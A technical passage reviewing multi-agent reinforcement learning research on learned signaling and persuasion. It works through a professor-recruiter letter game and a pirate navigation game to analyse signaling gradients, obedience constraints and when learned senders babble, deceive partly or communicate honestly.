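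For example, suppose the professor gives a weak student a grade equal to y plus a little random noise, and the recruiter hires with probability 0.2 + 0.4 · grade. Raising y raises every grade by the same amount, so the slope of the hiring probability with respect to y is 0.4. The ∇log π term is 0.4 for every student. The ∇log φ term also averages 0.4, but it varies widely from one student to the next. The signaling gradient is the sum of the two terms, which averages 0.8. Its direction is correct, so the doubling acts like a higher learning rate, but it also makes any penalty half as strong relative to the gradient.

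With discrete letters, the ∇log π term is only approximately correct. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016) developed the same technique independently in *The Concrete Distribution* and describe its gradients as low in variance but biased for the original discrete problem. If the recruiter's hiring probability in the letter game is a logistic (S-shaped) function of the letter, equal to 0.2 at letter 0 and 0.6 at letter 1, the straight-through version uses the curve's slope at the letter sent, which is 0.29 at letter 0 and 0.43 at letter 1. The true difference between the two hiring probabilities is 0.40. The term that Lin and colleagues added to remove bias therefore introduces bias when the letters are discrete.

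Learning may be faster with a biased estimate than with an unbiased one that is very noisy. Jang and colleagues trained networks to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. When each hidden variable had ten categories, the final error was 73.1 with the basic ∇log φ method and 59.0 with the biased Gumbel-Softmax method. If the signaling gradient beats the ordinary one in simulations, the reason could be less noise or larger steps, but not the correction of a bias. According to Maddison and colleagues, averaging exactly over the discrete options is always better where it is feasible. This is easy with two letters, because the professor needs only the difference between two hiring probabilities.

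### The effect on what the receiver learns

The sender's parameters do have a route to the receiver that bypasses the present signal. Today's letters are the data from which the recruiter learns, so η influences the θ of tomorrow. Lin and colleagues separate the two effects in an appendix:

∇π = (∂π/∂σ) · (∂σ/∂η) + (∂π/∂θ) · (∂θ/∂η)

"Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning" derives the signaling gradient using only the signal's immediate effect, and leaves the signal's effect on the receiver's learning to future work. The paper also says that the signaling gradient alleviates non-stationarity because the sender takes the receiver's policy into account. But non-stationarity arises from changes in that policy, which are described by the omitted learning effect.

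Two earlier methods for shaping other learners do include it. An agent trained by LOLA, the method of *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), maximizes

V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²)

where Δθ² is the other agent's next learning step, which itself depends on θ¹. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a repeated game in which each player gains in the short run by not cooperating, LOLA agents learned to cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against defectors. LIO, from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), trains an agent to pay rewards to others. It also differentiates through the recipient's next update, because a payment has no measurable effect until the recipient has learned from it. Lin and colleagues point out that a signal differs from a payment in this respect, since it changes what the receiver does at once.

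Lin and colleagues describe LOLA as a way of adapting to other agents' updates and suggest it for the receiver. Its stated purpose, however, is to influence those updates, which is what a sender needs to do. A calculation shows how much it might help. Let p be the probability that the recruiter hires a recommended student, and suppose it hires nobody else. The professor earns p(1 + 2y)/3 per student and the recruiter earns p(1 − 2y)/3. A learning step of size α then changes p by α(1 − 2y)/3. If the professor anticipates K such steps while keeping y fixed, the slope of its payoff is

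2p/3 − 8Kαy/9

With p = 0.9, α = 0.1 and y = 1/2, one step of look-ahead, as in LOLA, reduces the slope only from 0.60 to 0.56, so it would hardly slow the rise in y. The professor would have to look 14 steps ahead before raising y above one half became unprofitable.

LOLA has other weaknesses. According to *COLA* (2022), it assumes that the other agent is a simple learner that does no shaping of its own, and it can move away from stable solutions that simple learners would keep. A committed sender can instead account for the receiver's whole learning history. Probine and colleagues train a fixed scheme by gradient descent on the sender's payoff in a chosen round, averaged over the records the receiver might have gathered by then. Their method works best when the two agents have interacted only a few times.

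### How an unconstrained sender loses the receiver's trust

Let p₁ and p₀ be the probabilities that the recruiter hires after letters 1 and 0. The slope of the professor's payoff in y is

2/3 · (p₁ − p₀)

which is positive whenever the recruiter trusts the letters at all. It does not depend on y, so it gives the professor no reason to slow down near one half. Even against a recruiter who responded perfectly and at once, the slope would give no warning of the drop in the professor's payoff just past y = 1/2. *Multi-Sender Persuasion* deals with this kind of discontinuity by training a neural network designed to approximate such payoffs, but an ordinary gradient only measures the slope at the current point.

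The collapse of trust has a simple shape if both agents follow their exact slopes at the same speed. Suppose that p₀ = 0 and that the professor always recommends strong students. Then y grows at the rate 2p₁/3 and p₁ changes at the rate (1 − 2y)/3. Under these rates, the quantity

p₁² + (y − 1/2)²

stays constant, because the changes in its two parts cancel. The agents therefore move along a circle centered on y = 1/2, p₁ = 0. Neural networks would trace a different curve, but the forces on them are the same. Starting from y = 0.2 and p₁ = 0.5, the path is as follows.

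| Share of weak students recommended, y | Probability of hiring on a recommendation, p₁ | Professor's payoff | Recruiter's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.43 | −0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trust grows until y reaches one half and then shrinks, but the professor's payoff goes on rising for a while after that.

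The start of training is also risky. Lin and colleagues note that an untrained sender signals almost at random, so it can lose the receiver's trust before learning anything useful. If the professor sends each letter half the time for every student, both p₁ and p₀ fall, because hiring a random student loses 1/3 on average.

### From recommendations to signals of any kind

One-shot obedience constraints compare a recommended action with every other action. For signals that need not name an action, Lin and colleagues compare the receiver's response to one signal with its response to another. After signal σ, the receiver's posterior belief in state s is proportional to d(s) · φ(σ | s, o). Following its own policy earns it the average of Σₐ π(a | o, σ) · Wʲ(s, a) under that belief. Responding as if a different signal σ′ had arrived would earn the average of Σₐ π(a | o, σ′) · Wʲ(s, a). Requiring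 the former to be at least as large as the latter gives the extended obedience constraints:

C(σ, σ′) = Σₛ d(s) · φ(σ | s, o) · Σₐ [π(a | o, σ) − π(a | o, σ′)] · Wʲ(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair of signals σ and σ′

In the letter game, let x be the share of strong students who get letter 1. Hiring is worth 1 more than not hiring if the student is strong and 1 less if the student is weak, so

C(1, 0) = (p₁ − p₀) · (x − 2y) / 3

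With x = 1 and a recruiter who hires more often after letter 1, the constraint holds exactly when y is at most 1/2. The level of trust scales the whole expression but does not change this limit. The constraint for letter 0 also holds, because every student who gets letter 0 is weak.

#### A receiver that ignores the signals

Lemma 4.2 states that the extended constraints yield the same optimum as the ordinary ones. Lin and colleagues prove it by referring to a standard argument about information design, but the lemma does not hold for every receiver.

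If the receiver responds to every signal in the same way, the difference in square brackets is zero. Then C(σ, σ′) = 0 and every scheme satisfies the extended constraints, even if the receiver acts badly. For example, when a recruiter hires everybody, it loses 1/3 per student and the professor earns 1 per student, yet the scheme violates no extended constraint. Under the ordinary constraints, the professor can earn at most 2/3 per student.

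The lemma can fail even when the receiver partly follows the letters. If the recruiter always hires after letter 1 and half the time after letter 0, the professor can satisfy the extended constraints with y = 1/2 and earn 0.83, while the recruiter loses 0.17. The extended constraints compare only the responses that the receiver already makes to some signal, so they leave out better responses that the receiver never tries.

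The lemma holds if the receiver always responds to a given signal with the same action and every action is the response to some signal. Comparing signals then amounts to comparing actions. Adding up the constraints for all the signals that lead to an action gives the ordinary constraint for that action, and a sender can implement any obedient scheme by using one signal per action. A receiver that is still learning often doesn't meet these conditions, so during training the constraints protect it only to the extent that its responses are sensible.

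#### The case for a larger set of signals

If the extended constraints give no better optimum even when the lemma holds, the reason to use them must be that they help learning. Lin and colleagues argue that a receiver with one signal per action can only obey or ignore each recommendation. A learning sender will sometimes recommend the wrong action, and they expect these errors to push the receiver toward ignoring the sender altogether. With signals that describe the state, the sender has more than one way to get the response it wants. Lin and colleagues compare this redundancy to making a neural network larger than its task requires.

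These conjectures about training are reasonable, but no theorem supports them. A receiver with a random policy can also follow a recommendation part of the time, as the recruiter does with p₁ = 0.6. The letter game cannot test the conjectures because it has two states and two actions, so "strong" and "hire" are the same signal under different names. On the pirates' ship, the choice of signals matters. If a signal is one mark on a 5 × 5 map, there are 25 signals and 600 ordered pairs to check in every position, compared with 12 pairs for the four directions.

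Garrido-Merchán argues that when interests partly conflict, agents in equilibrium can't use much of a wide channel, so a coarse code may be the correct result rather than a failure of training. Probine and colleagues used their gradient method to design safety alerts for citizens who must learn what each alert means. The resulting schemes had fewer signals than the best scheme for citizens who already know the code, and they made the best response to each signal more distinct.

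### The penalty that stops the climb

Lin and colleagues combine the return and the constraints in one update:

η ← η + ∇Vⁱ + Σ λ(σ, σ′) · ∇min{0, C(σ, σ′)}

where the sum runs over pairs of signals. A constraint that holds contributes nothing. A violated one pushes η toward satisfying it, with the fixed strength λ.

In the letter game with x = 1, the slope in y for any y above one half becomes

2/3 · (p₁ − p₀) · (1 − λ)

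If λ is greater than 1, the slope is negative and the professor returns to one half, but if it is less than 1, the penalty is too weak and the professor keeps lying. The critical value rises to 2 if both terms of the signaling gradient estimate the full slope of the return. It also depends on the units of reward, so if every hire were worth 10 to the professor, λ would have to be ten times as large. Designers therefore have to tune λ for each game. A method called dual gradient descent avoids this tuning by raising λ while a constraint is violated and lowering it while the constraint holds. Lin and colleagues tried this method but preferred fixed weights because they performed better.

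The penalty also helps the letters become informative. Suppose the professor starts by sending letter 1 for half of all students and the recruiter happens to hire slightly more often after letter 1. C(1, 0) is then negative. With λ = 2, the combined slope is p₁ − p₀ in x and −2/3 · (p₁ − p₀) in y, so the professor sends letter 1 for more strong students and fewer weak ones. Without the penalty, both shares would rise. Both slopes are proportional to p₁ − p₀, which is zero once the recruiter ignores the letters. The penalty cannot restore the recruiter's trust after that, so the letters have to become informative first.

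#### A biased gradient for the constraint

To compute ∇C exactly, the sender would have to know how η changes the occupancy measure and the receiver's future returns. Lin and colleagues could not remove these dependencies with the method that worked for the return. Their estimate treats d and Wʲ as fixed and averages over the T states of a sampled episode:

∇C(σ, σ′) ≈ 1/T · Σₜ Σₐ [π(a | oₜ, σ) − π(a | oₜ, σ′)] · Wʲ(sₜ, a) · ∇φ(σ | sₜ, oₜ)

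The signal σ comes from the episode, and σ′ is a random alternative. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

In the original letter game the bias is zero, because letters affect neither the next student nor the value of hiring the current one. The bias is not zero in the version where one weak hire can end the game. With γ = 0.9, y = 1/2 and a recruiter who follows the letters, the approximation gives C(1, 0) a slope of −0.17 in y, while the true slope is −0.04. The approximation ignores that more lying makes the recruiter's future less valuable, so losing that future matters less. Here the approximation gets the sign right but makes the penalty about four times too strong, and in other games the sign could also be wrong.

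#### A margin for the receiver

At y = 1/2 the recruiter breaks even on each recommendation, so learning gives it no reason to hire more often. On the path in the table, a penalty that held the professor at y = 1/2 would leave p₁ at about 0.58 and the professor's payoff at 0.39. To give the receiver a stronger reason to trust the sender, Lin and colleagues also require the total of C(σ, σ′) over all pairs of signals to be at least some ε > 0.

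As stated, the requirement can be too weak. The total in the letter game also counts the recruiter's benefit from not hiring after letter 0. If the recruiter follows the letters completely, the total is 1/3 at y = 1/2, so any ε below 1/3 changes nothing. Requiring a margin on the hiring letter alone, C(1, 0) ≥ ε, works better. For a recruiter who follows the letters, this lowers the limit on y to (1 − 3ε)/2, which is 0.35 when ε = 0.1. The recruiter then gains from each recommendation on average, so p₁ can rise to 1. The professor ends up with 0.57, less than the 0.67 available against a perfectly obedient recruiter but more than the 0.39 from the path that stops at one half.

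*Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same device to protect a sender against a receiver whose prior belief is slightly wrong. A margin of order ε keeps the scheme obedient if the prior is off by about ε, and it lowers the sender's payoff by an amount of the same order. In the letter game, the loss is exactly ε. With y = 0.35, the recruiter should still follow the letters if it believes only 26 percent of students are strong, instead of 33 percent.

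### Access to the receiver during training

The ordinary policy gradient requires only the sender's own experience, but Lin and colleagues' additions also require information about the receiver, which the receiver might not want to share if it is self-interested.

| Part of the update | Information about the receiver |
| --- | --- |
| The ∇log φ term | None beyond the effects of its actions on the sender's rewards |
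| The ∇log π term | How its policy responds to small changes in the signal |
| The extended obedience constraints | Its probable response to signals that the sender did not send, and an estimate of its returns |

Lin and colleagues defend this access by citing a common practice in multi-agent learning, in which all the agents' data are available during training and each agent acts alone afterwards. The receiver in training could be a stand-in that the designers control. Or the sender could estimate the receiver's policy from its behavior. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) notes that LOLA can do the same. However, the constraints depend on the receiver's rewards, which behavior alone does not directly reveal.

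Lin and colleagues expect a sender trained in this way to persuade any rational, self-interested receiver it meets later. A new receiver would first have to learn the sender's code, because nothing in the game determines which letter stands for a strong student. The sender would also have to keep the same signaling scheme. If the designers freeze its parameters after training, they in effect commit it to one scheme. If it keeps learning from its own rewards without access to the receiver, it loses the penalty, and lying becomes profitable again as soon as the new receiver begins to trust it.

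## Simulations in which both agents learn without an announced policy

Self-interested learners sometimes develop informative signals without any constraint on the sender. In the clearest cases so far, the sender prefers different actions in different states, which gives it some reason to distinguish the states in its signals. However, the professor in the letter game wants every student hired, and without a constraint the professor and recruiter end up babbling.

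### Early experiments on learned communication

Research on learned communication began mostly with agents that share a reward. In 2016 Foerster and colleagues proposed two methods, RIAL and DIAL. According to Bhatt's *Inference-Based Deterministic Messaging for Multi-Agent Communication* (2020), RIAL treats a message as one more action and trains it with ordinary reinforcement learning, while DIAL passes gradients back through the communication channel during training. Lin and colleagues explain that these gradients come from the receiver's critic, the network that estimates the receiver's returns. DIAL therefore trains the sender to help the receiver. This suits agents that share a reward, but when interests differ, the sender may learn to help the receiver even if that lowers the sender's own reward.

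Agents that share a reward can still fail to learn a good code. Bhatt studied a game with three states, three messages and three actions, in which both agents always get the same payoff. When only the correct action for each state earned a reward, agents that learned separately found a perfect code. In a variant called the climbing game, where some mistakes lowered the payoff more than others, separate learners failed to find one, although a single controller for both agents succeeded. In some runs the sender used the same message for several states. When Bhatt had the sender choose the message that best helps the receiver infer the state, nearly all runs reached the best outcome. This method works only if it is in the sender's interest for the receiver to know the state.

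In *Emergent communication through negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), two agents with partly conflicting interests divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each knows only its own value for each item. They take turns for between 4 and 10 rounds, and if they don't agree by the end, both get nothing. An agent can make a proposal, which binds it if the other accepts, and can also send a string of arbitrary symbols, which is cheap talk. Cao and colleagues varied which of these channels the agents could use, and compared self-interested agents with prosocial ones, which are rewarded for the sum of both agents' payoffs. The table gives the agents' joint reward as a fraction of the maximum.

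| | No channel | Cheap talk only | Visible proposals only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-interested agents | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial agents | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The self-interested agents gained nothing from cheap talk. Their messages were mostly one repeated symbol, and which agent claimed all the items was random. The prosocial agents used the channel, but they already reached 0.95 without it, so most of their advantage came from the shared reward.

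Cao and colleagues concluded that language needs cooperation to emerge. They cited Crawford and Sobel for the claim that no communication should be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount. In Crawford and Sobel's model, however, communication becomes coarser as interests diverge and disappears only when the gap is large enough. Cao and colleagues also suspected that their agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games and so could not punish a lie.

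Jaques and colleagues tried another approach in 2019, which they called social influence. They rewarded the sender for messages that changed what the receiver did, in any direction, but this reward gave the receiver no reason to act on the messages. Lin and colleagues point out that receivers in these experiments followed a sender only when doing so benefited them, and conclude that the method lacked obedience constraints.

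### Informative signals without a constraint

In *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021), Noukhovitch and colleagues challenged the pessimistic view. They found that communication emerges in the negotiation game only if both agents benefit from it, and they got the agents to communicate by changing the game slightly. Their neural networks also learned to communicate in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game played on a circle, even though different actions were best for the sender and receiver.

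Nobody has worked out the equilibria of the circular game, so it is hard to judge how well those agents did. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) therefore returns to the original game on a line. The state is one of six evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The receiver wants its action to match the state, and the sender wants the action to exceed the state by a fixed bias b. Each agent's loss is the squared distance between the action taken and the action it wants. Both agents keep a table of estimated rewards, usually choose the option with the highest estimate, and experiment less as training goes on. Neither sees the other's policy or remembers past rounds.

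Such agents could learn, for example, a policy in which the sender reveals only whether the state is 0. The receiver then chooses 0 when the state is 0 and otherwise chooses 0.6, the average of the other five states. A sender with bias b wants the action b in state 0, which is closer to 0 than to 0.6 as long as b is below 0.3. In all the other states it prefers 0.6, provided that b is at least 0.1. With a bias of 0.25, the sender has no reason to lie, and the receiver's average squared error falls from 0.117 under babbling to 0.067. Above a bias of 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium.

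Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Every run in the main set-up converged, most of them to an equilibrium. This was not guaranteed because, as Garrido-Merchán notes, an agent can correctly treat its partner as a fixed part of the environment only if the partner has stopped learning. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. Below 0.1, they revealed everything only when the bias was close to zero, and revealed less as it grew. Agents that experimented for longer usually ended up closer to the best equilibrium.

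They also varied the number of messages. With only three messages for six states, the agents tended to reach the most informative equilibrium that three messages allow. With nine, they did about as well as with six but learned more slowly, and they left the spare messages unused. This is some evidence against Lin and colleagues' conjecture that a larger set of messages makes learning easier, but these agents kept a separate table entry for each message, and a neural network may behave differently.

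#### Learning that never settles

In a newer test, *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026), only the sender learns. The receiver knows the sender's current signaling scheme and always responds to it optimally, as if the sender announced each new scheme without promising to keep to it. The receiver is also myopic and does not try to influence what the sender learns.

A sender with no bias learns to stop babbling. Suppose the receiver chooses 0.5 after every message, and one message happens to become slightly more common in state 0.9. The receiver then responds to it with, say, 0.52. This reduces the sender's loss in state 0.9 from 0.160 to 0.144, so the sender uses the message there more often, which moves the receiver's response further in the same direction. In 1,000 simulations with 21 states, senders that started from babbling achieved between 98.0 and 99.5 percent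 of the possible gain from communication. Calvano and colleagues also prove that learning in this case cannot settle on an outcome below 98 percent of that gain.

This mechanism does not work in the letter game. If a letter becomes slightly more common for strong students, the recruiter's belief that the student is strong may rise from 33 to 36 percent after reading it, but a recruiter who responds optimally still hires nobody. The professor gains nothing from the change, so learning does not reinforce it. Calvano and colleagues' argument relies on a receiver whose action shifts with every small change in belief, whereas the recruiter's action changes only when its belief reaches one half.

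The simulated senders almost never learned to reveal everything, even with no bias. Early in training they often sent messages at random, so the receiver chose an action nearer the middle than each message implied. A sender in state 0.1 could correct for this by sending the message for 0.05. As senders exaggerated in this way, the states near either end eventually merged into groups that shared a message. Reducing the randomness very slowly nearly always prevented this merging.

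Calvano and colleagues prove that the sender cannot converge to any equilibrium once its bias exceeds a small threshold, which is 0.025 with 21 states. In their simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the highest states shared one or more stable messages. In each lower state, the sender kept switching to the message of a higher state to make the receiver choose a higher action. The message abandoned in the lowest states was then sent only by accident, so the receiver treated it as uninformative and responded with an action near the middle. The sender then began using it in middle states, and the cycle continued.

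Both agents nevertheless did better on average than in the best equilibrium. Their payoffs rise together because, when the receiver chooses the average state given the message, the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's expected loss plus b² under any scheme. A sender with commitment would therefore reveal everything, and the learners came closer to full revelation than any equilibrium does. In this game, learning can provide part of the benefit of commitment even when the sender has not committed. In the letter game, by contrast, the professor's best scheme leaves the recruiter with almost nothing, so more informative letters would not help them both.

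Condorelli and Furlan's agents nearly always settled instead of cycling like this. Calvano and colleagues attribute the cycling to random experimentation, which never quite stops in their model but fades to zero in Condorelli and Furlan's. The receivers also differ, with Calvano and colleagues' adjusting faster than the sender. They conjecture that a slower receiver would make signals less informative, because the sender would keep adapting to a response that had already changed.

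### Five methods in the letter game

Lin and colleagues trained the receiver with the same method throughout, an actor-critic version of the policy gradient, and compared five ways of training the sender. Two optimize the sender's own return without constraints, one with the ordinary policy gradient and the other with the signaling gradient. Two more use the same gradients but add a penalty for violating the extended obedience constraints. The fifth is DIAL. Each curve in their results averages at least 15 independent training runs with different random seeds, including runs that failed.

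| Training method for the sender | Outcome in the letter game | Professor | Recruiter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy gradient | Babbling | 0 | 0 |
| Signaling gradient | Babbling | 0 | 0 |
| Policy gradient with constraints | The professor's best scheme | nearly 2/3 | nearly 0 |
| Signaling gradient with constraints | The professor's best scheme | nearly 2/3 | nearly 0 |
| DIAL | Honest letters | 1/3 | 1/3 |

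(The payoffs are the theoretical values for each outcome.)

The outcome here depends on the constraints and hardly at all on the choice of gradient. Lin and colleagues expected the two gradients to perform alike because one student has no effect on the next. The collapse without constraints also fits the theory, since nobody gets hired in any equilibrium of this game. The experiment shows that a penalty during training can replace the sender's promise, but not that repeated interaction alone can.

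The DIAL sender learns to raise only the recruiter's reward, not its own, and the recruiter does best when it knows exactly who is strong. DIAL's honest letters are therefore not evidence that a self-interested professor would learn to be honest.

Lin and colleagues also plot the sum of the two rewards to show that a partly deceptive sender need not reduce the total. In this game the total could hardly reveal any harm, because it is 2/3 under both honest letters and the professor's best scheme. They add that raising the sender's rewards by a constant would put their method ahead of DIAL. This is true if the professor gets the bonus only for hires. With 2 points per hire, for example, the total is 1 under honest letters and 4/3 under the professor's best scheme. A constant added to all the professor's rewards, whether or not the recruiter hires, would raise both totals equally. The recruiter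 gets none of the increase in either case.

#### Two codes with the same meaning

The symbols 0 and 1 have no meaning at first. With some random seeds the professor learned to send 1 for strong students, and with others it learned to send 0. The recruiter always learned the code of the professor it trained with. Lin and colleagues display the signaling schemes separately for these two groups of seeds, because averaging across them would mix the two codes.

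The choice of code does not affect payoffs within a pair, but it would matter if the agents changed partners. Suppose a professor who uses letter 1 to recommend all strong students and 45 percent of weak ones meets a recruiter who has learned to hire on letter 0. Out of 300 students, the recruiter would hire 110, all of them weak. It would lose 110 points, compared with 100 if it hired everybody. Lin and colleagues did not test this, since their experiments pair each sender with the receiver that learned alongside it.

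#### Honesty as a setting

To measure honesty, Lin and colleagues take the difference between the two probabilities of sending letter 1:

|φ(1 | strong) − φ(1 | weak)|

The absolute value makes the measure the same for either code. It is 1 if the letters reveal everything, 0 if they reveal nothing, and about 1/2 under the professor's best scheme. The measure rose with both the penalty weight λ and the margin ε that the sender must leave for the receiver, and levelled off near λ = 3.75 and ε = 0.15, when the professor was already very honest.

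The effect of ε is stronger than the formula for the margin would suggest, since any value below 1/3 should change nothing once the recruiter follows the letters completely. Earlier in training, the requirement can matter because the total margin is smaller when the recruiter only partly trusts the letters. For example, if letter 1 raises the probability of hiring by only 0.3, a required margin of 0.15 limits the professor to recommending 37.5 percent of weak students. This may partly explain the effect, but it does not explain why the professor would stay so honest once trust had grown.

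Whatever the exact mechanism, the designers can make the same professor more or less honest by changing two numbers. A self-interested professor would have no reason to set either number higher than needed to win the recruiter's trust.

### Two pirates on a small map

The letter game has no sequence of connected states, so Lin and colleagues also tested the methods on Reaching Goals, the game of the navigator and the helmsman. Each island occupies one square of a grid. When the ship reaches an island, the island reappears on a random square away from the ship. Besides the rewards for reaching islands, each pirate receives a penalty after every step that depends on the ship's distance from that pirate's island. A detour toward one island therefore adds to the penalties of the pirate who wants the other, and it uses up some of the game's fixed 50 steps.

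Lin and colleagues describe a strategy that could work for the navigator. The navigator would usually direct the ship to its own island but allow a detour whenever the helmsman's island was closer. The helmsman would do better by following this advice than by wandering, and so would learn to trust it. Like the professor's best scheme, this strategy gives just enough useful advice to make the rest worth following.

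The agents' interests conflict more on the larger map because the islands are less likely to coincide. Lin and colleagues also scaled the rewards differently on the two maps.

| | 3 × 3 map | 5 × 5 map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that a new island appears on the other island's square | 1 in 8 | 1 in 24 |
| Factor applied to rewards | 20 | 12 |
| Factor applied to distance penalties | 5 | 3.5 |
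| Longest direct trip | 4 moves | 8 moves |
| Present value of an island at that distance, γ = 0.1 | 0.1 percent of its reward | 0.00001 percent |
| Present value of an island at that distance, γ = 0.8 | 51 percent | 21 percent |

The scaling factors are part of the tuning because the effect of a fixed penalty for breaking the constraints depends on the size of the rewards.

The signaling gradient produced the most striking gain on these maps, raising the sender's reward considerably. It had not done so in the letter game, where the most striking gain came from the constraints. Lin and colleagues conclude that the gradient is essential for sequential communication. The two games may differ because the navigator, unlike the professor, wants different actions in different states. The navigator wants the ship to go up in some positions and left in others, and sometimes the helmsman would benefit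 from the same move. This could leave room for useful signals even without a penalty.

Since the ordinary gradient is not biased in the way Lin and colleagues suppose, this advantage probably comes from less noise and larger steps. Noise probably matters more here than in the letter game, because a navigator who marks a square on the larger map has 25 possible signals, while the professor has only two. Giving the ordinary gradient a higher learning rate, or averaging it over all possible signals instead of sampling one, could separate these explanations, but none of the five methods does either.

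#### What the helmsman can see

Lin and colleagues also varied what the helmsman saw on the 3 × 3 map. It saw either nothing, only the ship's position, or both its own island and the ship's position. The navigator's reward fell as the helmsman saw more.

A helmsman that can see its own island has little use for the navigator, because it already knows where to go and how to get there, and the position of the navigator's island does not affect the helmsman's reward. The navigator still has private information, but none that the helmsman needs. The definition of a Markov signaling game rules out this situation. The experiment supports the idea that the sender's power comes from information the receiver lacks, although it tests the idea on only nine squares.

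#### How much foresight the task requires

A discount factor of 0.1 gives later rewards little weight in Reaching Goals. The reward for reaching an island four moves away adds almost nothing to the present value of a move, so the agents must learn mainly from the distance penalties, which come after every step and immediately favor a move in the right direction. A nearly myopic helmsman can therefore do well by choosing the move that brings it closer to its island, without planning the rest of the route.

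At 0.8, the highest value in Lin and colleagues' later runs, a distant island does matter, which makes those runs a more serious test of the model. But the helmsman has no memory, so the runs still don't test bargaining by a far-sighted receiver. Lin and colleagues suggest making the receiver aware of the sender's updates, so that it could learn to refuse profitable advice to get better advice later.

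It is also unclear how well the method scales, because the maps were small. Lin and colleagues trained four seeds at a time on two graphics cards, and the 5 × 5 map took up to a day. They used one sender and one receiver throughout, and the sender had access to the receiver's policy and to estimates of its returns during training. Lin and colleagues contrast their good results with the failure of the self-interested agents in Cao and colleagues' experiments, but those agents had no such access and played different games.

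### A sender that also acts

In *Joint Design of Information and Action in Markov Signaling Game*, Shi, Hua and colleagues (2024) extend the model to a sender that can act as well as signal. They argue that a sender with no actions of its own is unrealistic in many settings. Their algorithm, SAGOC (signaling-action gradient with obedience constraint), trains the sender's signaling scheme and action policy together and requires signals that the receiver is willing to follow. In their simulations, it outperformed the baseline algorithm when the sender could both act and signal.

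A sender that can also take actions can influence the receiver without being trusted. For example, a navigator who can lower the sails could slow the ship whenever it headed away from the navigator's island. The helmsman might then change course even if it ignored every signal. A higher reward for the sender could therefore come from better persuasion, better actions or the interaction between the two. Training the same sender with its signals switched off would show how much it gains from communication.

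## Simulations that vary the conflict of interest and let the sender charge

A sender that can make binding announcements learns to persuade by simple trial and error. Sreenivas and Larson simulated such a sender, varying how far the two agents' interests conflict and how much the receiver can see for itself. In some runs they also let the sender charge for its advice.

As before, p is the probability that the sender's advice at any step is best for the receiver rather than for the sender. The value of p is announced at the start of each episode.

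### The lowest p that the receiver will accept

Let R₁ be the receiver's return per episode if it always follows advice that is best for the receiver, R₂ its return if it always follows advice that is best for the sender, and R₀ its return without any advice. Sreenivas and Larson assume that the receiver follows the advice if

p · R₁ + (1 − p) · R₂ ≥ R₀, which means p ≥ (R₀ − R₂) / (R₁ − R₂)

The sender's return falls as p rises, so it should choose the lowest p that satisfies this condition, or 0 if the fraction is negative. In the letter game, R₁ is 1/3, R₂ is −1/3 and R₀ is 0, so the lowest acceptable p is 1/2. The professor recommends strong students under both kinds of advice, but recommends weak ones only when the advice is self-serving. The professor therefore recommends half of the weak students, as in the linear program.

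The formula is less accurate in longer games because it averages the returns from two whole episodes, one for each kind of advice, while the sender chooses which kind to give at every step. Suppose the receiver wants an object four squares to its left, the sender wants one four squares to the right, and the receiver always follows the advice. Consistent advice of either kind gets the receiver to an object in 4 steps. With p = 1/2, the receiver moves back and forth and needs 16 steps on average.

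### An announced scheme in the letter game

For the letter game, Sreenivas and Larson let the professor directly choose how often to recommend strong students and how often to recommend weak ones. The professor kept a running estimate of what each combination of rates earned, used one combination for 50 students at a time, and favored combinations that had done well. The recruiter saw the current combination as well as the letter. They ran 100 trials of 200,000 students each.

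The professor settled on two schemes. In one, it recommended all strong students and 45 percent of weak ones. The other was the same scheme with the letters swapped, so the professor sent the "recommend" letter for no strong students and 55 percent of weak ones.

If the recruiter always responded correctly, this scheme would earn the professor 0.63 per student and the recruiter 0.03. The actual averages were 0.54 and 0.06. The professor earns 1 per hire, while the recruiter earns 1 per strong hire and loses 1 per weak one, so these averages imply that the recruiter hired 90 percent of strong students and 36 percent of weak ones. The professor probably earned less than 0.63 because both agents kept trying other options. When the professor could adjust the share of weak students in steps of 2 percentage points instead of 5, it had 153 schemes to try and its average fell to 0.45.

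In steps of 5 percent, 45 percent is the highest share that leaves the recruiter a gain from hiring. In simulations by Probine and colleagues on random persuasion problems, the textbook optimum did poorly no matter how many samples the receiver had, because it can leave the receiver indifferent between two actions.

This professor did not need a penalty for violating the obedience constraints, whereas the professor in Lin and colleagues' experiments ended up babbling without one. The difference comes from the announcement: if the professor tries recommending 60 percent of weak students, the recruiter can see this and stop hiring, and the professor learns that the whole scheme earns a low reward. Calvano and colleagues note that their sender, which cannot commit to a scheme, gets no such feedback. It adjusts its messages one state at a time, and the receiver cannot tell when it is experimenting.

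### Apples, diamonds and the receiver's sight

The second test uses a 10 × 10 grid with one apple and one diamond, each of which reappears elsewhere when the receiver collects it. The receiver gets a reward of 1 for an apple and nothing for a diamond. The sender gets cos θ for an apple and sin θ for a diamond, where the angle θ measures the conflict of interest. At 0° the two agents get the same rewards, at 45° the sender gets the same reward for either object, and at 90° it gets a reward only for diamonds. At 180° it loses 1 for every apple.

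The sender sees the whole grid. A receiver with poor sight sees the squares within one step, about 10 percent of the grid, and one with good sight sees up to five steps away, about 50 percent. At each time step the receiver chooses whether to take the sender's advice. If it declines, it moves toward the nearest apple in view, or at random if it sees none. Sreenivas and Larson trained the agents for 2,000 episodes and averaged the results over ten trials.

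| Conflict of interest | Receiver, poor sight | Sender, poor sight | Receiver, good sight | Sender, good sight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 53.72 | 53.72 | 53.67 | 53.67 |
| 45° | 33.24 | 49.54 | 46.59 | 32.20 |
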